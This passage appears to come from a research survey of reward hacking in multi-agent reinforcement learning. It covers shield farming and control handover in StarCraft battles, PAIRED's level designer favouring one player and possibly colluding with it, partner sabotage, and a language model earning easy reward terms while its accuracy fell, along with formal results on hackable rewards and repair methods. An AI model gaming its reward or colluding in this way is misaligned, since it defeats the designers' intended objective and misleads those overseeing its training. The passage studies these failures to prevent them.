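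Other fixes are less complete. With a larger victory bonus, a team can still farm first and collect the bonus afterwards. Leaving shields out of the reward would stop teams from farming Zealots, but they could still farm health, because some other units slowly regenerate it and one battle includes an enemy Medivac, which heals other enemy units.

### When farming beats winning

Discounting, which the table's totals leave out, makes waiting less attractive. Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Once the last Zealot's shield is down, killing the Zealot immediately earns 310 points, while waiting for the shield to regrow fully and then killing it earns 360. If the attacks take no time, waiting is better under the losses-only rule only if the shield regrows within 14 steps. Under the absolute-value rule, the limit is about 29 steps, because the team also earns points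 during the wait.

A team that can win quickly therefore has less reason to farm than one that needs a long time. Three Stalkers need a long time to beat five Zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance but lose to Zealots up close, so they have to shoot, retreat and shoot again, a technique called kiting. Samvelyan and colleagues report that this takes at least 100 steps, and a victory bonus of 200 that is 100 steps away is worth only about 73 at the start. Kiting also gives the Zealots' shields time to recover.

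Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021) found shield farming in this battle in the released benchmark while testing a new algorithm, MA-Trace, in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In one training run they plotted, the Stalkers soon won almost every battle. Later, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. Across ten runs, the median win rate ended at 0%.

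The early wins rule out a learning trap, since the agents had found the intended behaviour and then left it for something that earned more reward. COMA, an older algorithm, also had a median win rate of 0% in this battle, but it had the same rate in six others and had probably just failed to learn. The win rate alone can't distinguish farming from a failure to learn. The return can help, because it can exceed 20 only if the enemies have regenerated. A return above 20 is a good reason to watch the replays, though it isn't proof of farming, since enemies also regenerate somewhat when the agents are trying to win.

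Three other algorithms, MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX, won 98% to 100% of these battles. It isn't clear why they didn't farm shields. Zawalski and colleagues trained for up to three days, usually about 300 million steps, and a long run gives agents more time to find an exploit. Their figures for the other algorithms come from earlier papers, and the benchmark's code page, WhiRL's *SMAC*, warns that performance is not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II.

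MA-Trace also won 85% to 100% of the time in five other battles against Protoss units, so a shielded enemy and a reward for damage don't always lead to farming. How long the battle takes and how safely the team can retreat probably matter as well.

In a battle called corridor, the same algorithm found a strategy that looks just as odd but is legitimate. This time the agents control the Zealots, and six of them face 24 Zerglings, which are small, fast and individually weak. The designers expected the Zealots to block a narrow passage so that only a few enemies could attack at once. Instead, one or two Zealots drew most of the Zerglings away and died, while the others hid in a corner. The survivors then attacked the Zerglings from behind and killed them one by one. The default reward does not penalize losing a unit, but the sacrifice also served the real objective, and the team won 91% of the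 time.

### What later versions changed

Dharna and colleagues write that the shield exploit "was patched". If so, the patch can't have fully fixed the default reward, because Zawalski and colleagues ran into the exploit two years after the benchmark's release. Samvelyan and colleagues had encouraged everyone to train with the default reward so that results would be comparable. Researchers who followed this advice kept the incentive to farm shields.

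Many later versions and studies, including SMAClite, kept the same basic reward. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats a reward for damage as the convention. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does too, and it uses the same bonuses of 10 for a kill and 200 for a win in a harder set of battles called SMAC-Hard+.

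In many of the original battles, agents could win a fair share of the time by following a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the enemy. The best-known successor, *SMACv2* (2022), makes memorised sequences less useful by generating new battles automatically and testing agents on ones they haven't seen. This wouldn't by itself stop farming, which depends on how the reward counts damage.

Some researchers have removed the damage term to make exploration harder, which also removes the incentive to farm. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes a version that gives no reward for damage but 10 points for each kill, which a team can earn only once per enemy. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) rewards the team only when all the enemies are dead. These rewards give agents much less guidance, and Zawalski and colleagues consider a plain win-or-lose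 reward prohibitively hard to learn from in most of the battles. Potential-based shaping, which rewards only the discounted change in a score, would keep the guidance without the incentive to farm.

### Letting the game's AI fight

A reward for victory alone has no damage term to farm, but it didn't prevent the second exploit. Foerster recalls that in the first experiments without reward shaping, rewards rose and the researchers thought training was going well. When they looked at the agents' behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control". There, StarCraft's built-in AI, which Foerster describes as "pretty competent", took control of the team and fought the battle for them.

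The exploit was much easier to learn than the intended behaviour. The agents could hand over control just by moving until they crossed a boundary, whereas winning by themselves required several agents to learn to move, choose targets and coordinate from a single result at the end of the battle.

SMAC's sparse reward option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which could guide training towards the boundary, as some invented win rates illustrate. Suppose the two armies are equal and the built-in AI wins half the battles it takes over, so handing over control earns 0 on average. A beginner team that wins 5% of its own battles averages −0.9 and would gain by leaving, while a well-trained team that wins 95% averages +0.9 and would lose by leaving.

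On these numbers, handing over is partly a learning trap, because agents that have learned to fight well earn more than agents that hand over control. Foerster doesn't report how often the built-in AI won, so how the two really compare is unknown. But better learning wouldn't reliably solve the problem. In a battle that the built-in AI always won, handing over would earn the maximum reward, and the agents would have no reason to learn to fight. The underlying fault is that the environment let a team collect the reward for a battle that another program had fought.

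Samvelyan and colleagues changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. They also limited the game's help in two other ways. In ordinary StarCraft, an idle unit that comes under attack fights back without an order, so an agent could have earned reward for damage its unit did while standing still. For SMAC, they replaced the allied units with copies that never attack automatically and left the enemy's units unchanged. They also allowed agents to attack only enemies within shooting range, which limits the use of a built-in command that makes a unit walk towards a distant enemy and attack it. They say they wanted agents to discover tactics themselves and control to stay decentralised, and they don't present either measure as a response to Foerster's exploit.

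Shield farming came from a feature-based reward that measured total damage when the designers wanted dead enemies and victories. Turning off shield regeneration would also have stopped it, but would have changed the game the agents were supposed to learn. In the handover, the reward measured victory correctly but did not account for who had won.

Dharna and colleagues point out that if the designers had penalized agents for triggering the handover, the collection would have listed it as a flaw in the reward. But like the boundary fine in tag, a penalty would not have made the handover impossible. With the invented win rates, beginners would still have gained by triggering it at any penalty below 0.9.

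## A level designer that sides with one player

In the StarCraft battles, researchers designed the environment and the agents found loopholes in it. In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), a learner called the level designer builds the levels instead. Two other learners play them, and the level designer's reward is the difference between their scores. In one version, the level designer seems to have increased that difference by making the task harder for one player than for the other.

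### What the gap is meant to measure

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted to train agents that could handle levels they had never seen, such as mazes. Random levels rarely contain anything as structured as a maze. A level designer rewarded whenever the agent fails can make the level unsolvable by walling off the goal, and the agent then learns nothing from it.

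PAIRED instead rewards the level designer for the agent's regret, the shortfall between the agent's score and the best possible score on the same level. An impossible level has no regret, since the best possible player would fail too. The best possible score is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second player as a stand-in for the best one. The agent that the researchers care about is the protagonist, and the stand-in is the antagonist. On a level θ, the estimate of regret is

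gap(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

where U is a player's return. The level designer and the antagonist both receive the gap as their reward, and the protagonist receives minus the gap. Despite the names, the two players never meet, because each plays its own copy of the level.

In the maze experiments, a player scored 1 − 0.9M/T for reaching the goal at step M, where T was the maximum number of steps, and 0 if it never reached the goal. The table applies this rule to four invented levels with T = 250.

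| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, both arrive in 25 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Small maze, only the antagonist arrives, in 50 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Large maze, only the antagonist arrives, in 150 steps | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The level designer gets the highest reward from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Once the protagonist can solve the small maze, the gap between the two players' scores there closes, and the level designer has to build a harder level. If it were rewarded only for the protagonist's failure, the last three levels would give it the same reward.

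Protagonists trained with this method solved 40% of trials in a hand-made labyrinth and 18% in a harder maze, neither of which they had trained on. Agents trained against a level designer rewarded only for making them fail solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels solved no trials in either maze.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that the protagonist ends up with the smallest possible worst-case regret if all three learners reach a Nash equilibrium and the level designer and antagonist jointly play their best response to the protagonist. Training may never reach this point. A weaker result requires no coordination between the designer and antagonist: at any equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, because otherwise it could copy the antagonist's policy and bring the gap to zero. Both proofs assume that the protagonist and antagonist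 face the same level.

### Stronger forces for the protagonist

Dharna and colleagues report that Dennis's team tried PAIRED on a simulated robot and training failed. The level designer could change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving, instead of building a level in advance. It appeared to tell the two players apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the antagonist's task easier. This increased the gap without the antagonist having to be more skilful.

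The researchers saw the difference in forces but did not fully work out how the level designer recognised the players. The players may have begun to move through different states, so that the robot's current state showed which policy was controlling it. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the level designer could recognise. That would be collusion, although the antagonist and the level designer would not need to agree or exchange messages, only to repeat whatever raised their own rewards. The account first appeared in the 2026 collection and gives no measurements, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

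An experimenter could narrow down the explanation by putting a copy of the antagonist's policy in the protagonist's place. If the copy got the gentle treatment, the level designer was responding to behaviour. The protagonist could then close the gap by imitating the antagonist, but it might learn a signal that the designer recognises instead of learning to move under harsh treatment. If the copy got the harsh treatment, information about the players' roles was leaking in some other way, and even a perfect copy of the antagonist would score worse than the original.

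Both routes were reward hacking, because the level designer and antagonist raised their reward while the protagonist, the agent the setup was meant to train, got worse levels to train on. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flaw in the reward, but it also depended on the lack of a constraint forcing the level designer to treat the players alike.

### Why a gap rewards holding a player back

Suppose that both players score 50 when the level designer treats them alike.

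| What changes | Antagonist | Protagonist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The antagonist learns a new skill | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| The level designer eases the antagonist's task | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| The level designer pushes the protagonist harder | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| The level designer does both | 70 | 30 | 40 |

Only the new skill shows the protagonist something it could learn, but the other changes produce at least as much reward. The same is true of any reward equal to one agent's score minus another's, because taking a point from the second agent increases the reward exactly as much as adding a point to the first.

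The harm depends on whose score each learner can affect. PAIRED's players can't disturb each other's episodes, so on a given level the antagonist maximises the gap by maximising its own score. Only the level designer can affect both scores directly. When Dennis and colleagues trained both players on their ordinary scores and gave only the level designer the gap as its reward, the players learned to solve more complex mazes, which the team attributed to the gap being a noisy reward. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED in this form. Changing the players' reward doesn't remove the exploit, because a level designer that can make one player's task easier still gains by doing so, and that player still scores higher by staying recognisable.

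A level designer can show this kind of favouritism only if it can tell the players apart and treat them differently, so removing either ability prevents it. In the mazes, the designer places every block before play begins, and both players get the same maze. The experiment with a simulated one-legged hopping robot that Dennis and colleagues published in 2020 had similar protection. The designer added torques to the robot's joints at each step, but it observed only the time step, and both players received the same torques. The paper doesn't present this setup as a response to the earlier failure.

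With these restrictions, PAIRED kept the hopper's task feasible, whereas a level designer rewarded only for the hopper's failure reduced its score to zero once the designer had full strength. The PAIRED hoppers also coped better with changes in mass and friction. However, a level designer that observes only the time can't respond to a robot's stumble by testing how it recovers.

The gap can also reflect luck, even when both players get identical levels. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average over several attempts from the antagonist's best attempt. Suppose two equally good players each solve a level half the time, scoring 0.8 when they do and zero otherwise. Over many attempts, the antagonist's best score is almost certainly 0.8 and the protagonist's average is about 0.4, so the level designer receives a reward of about 0.4 even though the players are equally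 good.

### Sabotage by a partner

Researchers can also use PAIRED to prepare an agent for unfamiliar teammates by replacing the level designer with a learning partner. The partner plays with the protagonist in some episodes and the antagonist in others, and its reward, like the designer's, is the difference between their scores. The partner can spoil an episode through its own actions during play, whereas a maze is fixed before the episode starts.

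In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah, Dennis and colleagues (2025) tested this in a game where two players collect red or green coins and score when they meet with matching coins. Training with PAIRED broke down through sabotage, and the protagonist's reward reached only 0.13. Their fix requires the partner's policy to be a best response to at least one possible teammate policy. The partner can therefore collect only red coins, because that is a best response to a teammate who also collects red, but it cannot refuse to collect any coins.

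With this rule, the protagonist's reward reached 0.93. Lauffer and colleagues then froze the trained agents and looked for partners that followed the rule but exposed the agents' weaknesses. Against partners trained to maximise regret, the repaired version of PAIRED scored 0.84, while an agent trained only with copies of itself scored 0.16. This suggests that the rule still allowed useful challenges during training. However, training required more computation, and the team has not proved that its method always converges to policies that satisfy the rule.

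Some methods for finding varied teammates use a similar reward. They reward a pair for scoring highly together and poorly with outsiders, on the theory that incompatible pairs must have found different ways to play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how agents can earn this reward with a "handshake", even if the pairs play in the same way. In the cooking game Overcooked, one agent puts a plate in an odd place. Its usual partner picks the plate up, and the two cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the first agent treats its partner as an outsider and deliberately plays badly.

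Sarkar and colleagues' remedy keeps agents from reliably recognizing which kind of pairing they are in. Some training episodes begin with a mixture of moves from both kinds, then switch without notice to play with the usual partner, where sabotage loses reward. Lauffer and colleagues found that this wasn't enough in a small Overcooked kitchen. The agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that an outsider couldn't finish any dishes, scoring 220 with their own partners and 2 with others. Agents trained under the best-response rule scored 240 with both, which suggests that this kitchen allowed little real variety in strategy.

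A small game from the same paper shows why hiding identities can fail. One player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one pair plays A and C and another plays B and E. Each pair scores 1 together, and players score 0 if they exchange partners. If the first pair's column player switches from C to D, its score with its own partner falls to 0.9, but its score with the other pair's row player falls to −1, so the difference rises from 1 to 1.9. D is worse than C whichever row the partner chooses, yet the reward is higher for D. The players choose once, at the same time, so they cannot recognise a partner by its behaviour before acting. The exploit only needs an action that hurts the outsider more than the usual partner.

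PAIRED relies on the same inequality when it works properly, since a good level is harder for the protagonist than for the antagonist. The difference is that the protagonist could learn to overcome the difficulty. *ROTATE* (2025), a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, uses this distinction to define sabotage. A teammate sabotages the game if it lowers what even the best possible partner could achieve from that point. If another partner could still do well, the agent's low score is useful because it reveals a way of playing that the agent hasn't learned.

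### When the gap gives the wrong lesson

PAIRED can also fail when the level designer favours neither player. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if both players fail a level, the gap is zero whether the level is impossible or just too hard for them so far. Dennis and colleagues saw something similar in the mazes when they tried a level designer that went through all 169 squares in turn and decided what to put in each. In the mazes its players solved, the shortest path to the goal averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version they adopted. They suspect that its random early levels were mostly impossible, which left the players nothing to learn from and the level designer no gap to increase.

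Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, found that PAIRED failed to learn when the levels were websites with forms to fill in. Early in training the two players scored about the same, so the gap between their scores gave little information about which sites were useful. An antagonist that stops improving also limits the protagonist, which then only has to match it. Gur and colleagues dropped the fixed roles and rewarded the level designer with the better player's score minus the average of the two. They also encouraged the designer to use fewer page elements while the players were doing badly. With both changes, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time on some of the easiest test tasks.

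Dropping the roles does not remove the incentive for favouritism. If the players score 70 and 30, the level designer receives the higher score minus the average, 70 − 50 = 20, which is half the original gap. If it can treat the players differently, it can favour either one. Dropping the roles also does not always improve results. Dennis and colleagues had tried flexible roles in their mazes and got worse results than with a fixed antagonist.

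*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a car-racing game in which the protagonist fell behind and never recovered. The level designer settled on simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't. After five million training steps, the protagonist still failed on plain round tracks, even though both players had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm. The protagonist's learning was stuck, although driving better would have raised its reward. The level designer kept earning a high reward, because its gap-based reward is highest for an easy track that only the antagonist can drive.

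Mediratta and colleagues had the players imitate each other and gave all three learners a bonus for keeping their choices varied. In the racing game, the protagonist drove better on unfamiliar tracks than agents trained with Robust PLR, a leading rival method. In one set of mazes, where only the protagonist imitated the antagonist, the two changes together raised the average success rate from 24% to 59%, close to Robust PLR's 64%. Imitation alone lowered it to 18%. Imitation might also make it harder for the level designer to favour one player, because players that behave alike are harder to tell apart.

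Robust PLR instead avoids the problem by having no antagonist and no learning designer that could favour one. It generates levels at random and replays those on which the agent seems to have most left to learn. *TRACED* (2025) explains that it estimates regret from the agent's own record, for instance by using the highest return the agent has achieved on a level in place of the unknown best. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that learned level designers still struggle to keep their levels varied and tend to perform worse than replay methods, even with fixes like those of Mediratta and colleagues.

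## The case for feature-based rewards and its formal limits

PAIRED's level designer can raise its reward by treating the two players unequally. There are good arguments for trying to prevent such problems by building rewards from features that people can measure and check, but two sets of theorems limit how much protection this can give.

### From weights to returns

Suppose that agent i's reward at each step is a weighted sum of features:

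Rᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ · φ(s, a)

Here s is the state, a lists the actions of all the agents, φ(s, a) lists the values of the features, and wᵢ lists agent i's weights. The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. Because the weights stay the same throughout an episode, they can be taken outside the sum over time, and the agent's expected return is

Jᵢ(π) = wᵢ · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)]

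The joint policy π contains the policies of all the agents, and μ(π) lists each feature's discounted total, averaged over episodes. An agent can therefore raise its return only by changing these totals. Two joint policies with the same totals give each agent the same return, even if the agents behave differently.

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) states that rewards built from weighted features fit almost all games designed by people, because the rewards in those games depend on a few objects or events. In navigation, the features might be the distance to the target and whether the agent has arrived. In strategy games, they might be the number of enemy units of each type destroyed. A team's joint reward can also be a feature, and its weight then sets how much an agent gains from its teammates' success. Tang and colleagues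 use these rewards to search for varied strategies and don't present them as a protection against exploits.

Writing a reward as a weighted sum of features doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. In a game with finitely many states and actions, a designer could define a separate feature for every combination of state and actions, equal to 1 when that combination occurs and 0 otherwise. Any reward in that game could then be written as a weighted sum of features, including rewards that agents can hack. Any protection has to come from using a few well-chosen features with sensible weights.

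### The arguments for features

The claim that feature-based rewards reduce exploitation in multi-agent games is more often implied than stated. The closest explicit argument concerns a single agent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) argues that if the true reward is known to be a weighted sum of known features, training can make an agent more robust to errors in the written reward, and people can see which errors would harm its performance most.

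That second benefit is a strong argument for features in general, because a designer can read a weighted sum and weigh its terms against each other before any training. Tag's code, for example, shows that a prey loses less by stepping over the boundary than by being touched. Separate terms also make faults easier to trace. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training language models, recommends combining a reward for correct answers with terms for cost, redundancy and other behaviour, each aimed at a specific failure. If a failure returns, the designer knows which term to look at.

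Features can also track the goal more closely than a game's built-in score does. NetHack's score rewards killing monsters on the early levels, whereas the number of levels descended would at least measure progress towards the amulet.

Feature-based rewards also let designers infer the weights from people's judgements instead of guessing them. With three features, only two ratios between weights matter, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking of episodes unchanged. If somebody prefers an episode with 10 captures and 4 collisions to one with 8 captures and no collisions, the 2 extra captures must outweigh the 4 collisions, so a collision matters less than half as much as a capture.

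One such comparison still leaves many possible weights. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick one of the rewards that fit the feedback and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option that does best under the worst reward that still fits, and calculating how bad that worst case is. If the worst case is too bad, the designer needs more feedback.

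### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can apply similar caution to a reward that somebody has written down. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of that name, the agent treats the written weights as evidence about what the designer wants. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w̃ stands for the written weights and w* for the true ones, the probability of writing w̃ is proportional to

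exp(β w* · φ̃)

where φ̃ lists the feature totals that an agent trained on w̃ would produce in that environment, and β says how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each possible set of true weights.

If a feature never appears in the designer's environment, its weight doesn't affect how the agent behaves there, so the weight the designer wrote is no evidence of the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid where a robot has to reach a target. The designer's map had only dirt and grass, but the test maps were 5% lava. The robot sampled plausible weights and chose the route with the best worst-case result across them.

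Suppose each step subtracts 1 point. The direct route takes 4 steps, 2 of them over lava, and a detour around the lava takes 8. If the robot takes lava's written weight of 0 literally, it compares −4 with −8 and walks into the lava. If it instead plans for the worst case over plausible weights from −5 to 5, the direct route scores −14 and the robot takes the detour.

Another test was closer to reward hacking. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed on the designer's map, but on the test maps one sensor read some cells as target and the other read them as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for those cells. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. It also avoided lava fairly well when it had only 50 raw measurements of each cell and no lava feature. It did worse when the written reward depended on a program that classified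 each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as carefully as lava. The method also fails if no weighted sum of the available features comes close to the true reward. Their example is terrain described only by its red, green and blue colour values. All the tests involved a single robot.

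### Hacked sums of features

Most of the hacked rewards in the games described so far were already sums of features. The reward in tag adds up touches and boundary penalties, and the StarCraft reward adds up damage, kills and victories. PAIRED's gap is a sum of two measured scores with weights of 1 and −1. The designers could read every term and still didn't foresee what agents would do. In hide-and-seek, the fault was in the simulated physics, which no choice of weights would fix.

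*What Broke & Why* also reports training a language model on its own recommended reward, a weighted sum of five terms. The model improved at first, but around step 1,302 its accuracy began to fall while its scores for the other behaviour kept rising. Each term in a sum adds to the reward independently, so the model could earn the easy points without giving correct answers. A designer could award those points only for correct answers, but the reward would no longer be a weighted sum of the original five terms.

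*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces such failures to summing the reward terms. If two terms have equal weight, scores of 1 and 0 give the same total as two scores of 0.5, so training treats the two behaviours as equally good. It may then settle on whatever improves the easier term, while the signal from the harder one weakens.

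The same thing can happen with several agents. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a game between language-model agents in which each message earned 0.02 points during some phases. The agents began sending duplicate messages, but they also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A designer who read the reward would have had good reason to expect the duplicate messages but not the duplicate diary entries.

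Adding a sensible reward term can also make learning harder. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) studies a task in which an agent opens its door with a key and should then drop the key for another agent to use. When researchers added a penalty of 0.5 for each step that an agent kept the key after opening its door, the agents seemed to avoid the key altogether. This looks like a learning trap, since an agent could still collect its reward by opening its door and quickly dropping the key. A bonus for dropping the key, however, sped up learning.

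### When a written reward and the true one disagree

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They illustrate this definition with a cleaning robot in a house that has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot's policy is a choice of which rooms to clean.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Written reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
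| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

The written reward can safely leave out the kitchen if it keeps the other two rooms. If it also leaves out the bedroom, it is unsafe because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. Equal weights are safe in the third row but not in the last, where they favour cleaning the attic and bedroom, which have a true value of 2.5, over cleaning the kitchen, which has a true value of 3.

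These verdicts assume that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room some of the time. Under the proxy reward in the first row, cleaning only the attic earns 1, and its true reward is also 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten earns a proxy reward of 0.9 but a true reward of 1.9. The second policy has a lower proxy reward but a higher true reward, so the pair is now hackable.

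Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy and all its close neighbours. Two rewards are unhackable over such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid this result, because both sets contain open sets.

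A return is a weighted sum of feature totals, with weights w̃ in the written reward and w* in the true reward. Let d be the change in feature totals when an agent switches from one policy to another. The switch raises the written return if w̃ · d is positive, and it raises the true return if w* · d is positive. Unless one set of weights is a positive multiple of the other, some change d raises the written return and lowers the true one. An agent that can shift the feature totals slightly in every direction can make such a change.

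A reward built from the right features can still be hacked if one weight is slightly off. Suppose a capture is worth 1 and the correct penalty for a collision is 0.5, but the designer sets it to 0.4. A policy change that adds 9 captures and 20 collisions raises the return under the designer's reward by 1 and lowers the true return by 1.

By the same formula, when the written reward favours a change, the true loss can't exceed the error in the weights multiplied by the change in the feature totals. In the example, the error is 0.1 per collision and there are 20 extra collisions, so the loss is at most 2. Having the right features and nearly the right weights therefore limits the damage from exploits but doesn't rule them out. If the designer omits a feature, the error is that feature's entire true weight, so the loss may be large.

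For any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable written reward that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, so the result fails when there are only two. If the true reward is higher for the first policy, a written reward can only copy that ranking, reverse it, which makes the reward hackable, or rank the two equally, which makes it trivial. Most trained agents have continuously adjustable policies, so the finite case seldom applies to them.

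A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking, because the definition also counts pairs of policies in which the better one scores badly under the written reward, and an agent in training is unlikely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work ignore small losses. Their theorems also assume one agent in a fixed environment, so they apply to each agent in a Markov game as long as the other agents' policies stay the same.

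### What an omitted feature can do

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a reward omits something people care about. In their model, the world has several attributes, people want more of each, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The reward includes only some of these attributes. If the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as one is above that value, the agent can give up a little of it to gain more of an attribute the reward includes.

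How bad this is depends on how low the attributes left out of the reward can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that continued optimisation eventually pushes people's utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. A large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one of the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough.

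The paper illustrates the model with a recommendation system that affects four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table adds an invented starting point and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
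|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the reward and utility rise together, so the reward would appear to work in a short test. Past the midpoint, utility falls and ends below where it started.

The limited resources in a multi-agent game might be time and energy. In an invented example, three robots inspect warehouse shelves. The designer cares about coverage (shelves inspected), collisions and energy use, with true weights of 2, −3 and −0.5. The table compares two joint policies.

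| | Coverage | Collisions | Energy | True return | Return without energy | Return without collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing | 30 | 2 | 40 | 34 | 54 | 40 |
| Steady work | 26 | 1 | 20 | 39 | 49 | 42 |

Compared with steady work, rushing adds 4 shelves (worth 8 points), 1 collision (−3) and 20 units of energy (−10), so steady work is better by 5 points under the true reward. If the reward leaves out energy, rushing scores better by 5, and a team that learns to rush is hacking its reward. Energy is the only feature whose removal changes which strategy scores higher.

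The designer could avoid this by including energy in the reward, even without knowing its exact weight. For these two policies, any penalty above 0.25 per unit makes steady work score higher, although the true value is 0.5.

### When the other agents keep learning

With several learners, agent i's return is wᵢ · μ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), where π₋ᵢ are the policies of all the other agents. The weights wᵢ stay fixed, but the feature totals μ change as the other agents learn. Leaving a feature out of the reward can therefore become harmful even if it was harmless at the start of training.

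Suppose a busier warehouse uses the same weights but leaves collisions out of the reward. A robot that speeds up inspects 4 more shelves and uses 6 more units of energy, which raises its written return by 8 − 3 = 5, whatever its teammates do. The number of extra collisions depends on how fast the teammates are moving.

| Teammates | Extra collisions | Change in written return | Change in true return |
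|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | +5 | +2 |
| Fast | 4 | +5 | −7 |

While the other robots are slow, speeding up increases both the written reward and the true reward. But the other robots learn from the same reward, so they speed up too, which makes the omission from the written reward harmful.

Inverse reward design would face the same difficulty. It interprets the written weights by the feature totals they would produce in the designer's environment, which in a multi-agent game includes the other agents. If the designer assumed slow robots, the missing collision term is weak evidence of how much collisions matter among fast ones. An agent would have to recognise that its teammates' new behaviour had made the old evidence unreliable, much as the robot in Lavaland has to recognise new terrain.

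Good features also can't ensure that each agent is rewarded for the right ones. The crate counts at the doorway were accurate, but each robot's reward gave no weight to the other's count.

### Repairing a reward

Because no designer can list every relevant feature in advance, much recent work tries to repair a faulty reward or limit the harm it does. Most of this work involves a single learner.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a human-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. People compare episodes from an agent trained on the current reward with episodes from a reference policy, which need not be very good. The method tries to leave the written reward unchanged where it matches people's preferences. Otherwise, it mainly lowers the reward for the episode people judged worse, on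 the assumption that most exploits arise because some behaviour earns too much reward.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks known for reward hacking. In one, a policy for managing a pandemic kept strict lockdowns in place when infection rates were low because its reward left out their political cost. In another, self-driving cars rewarded for the average speed of traffic blocked a motorway's on-ramp so that other cars couldn't merge. The repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference in all four tasks, and the method matched or beat every alternative tested. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, so the tests don't show how well the method works with people's judgements. In a task about dosing insulin, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

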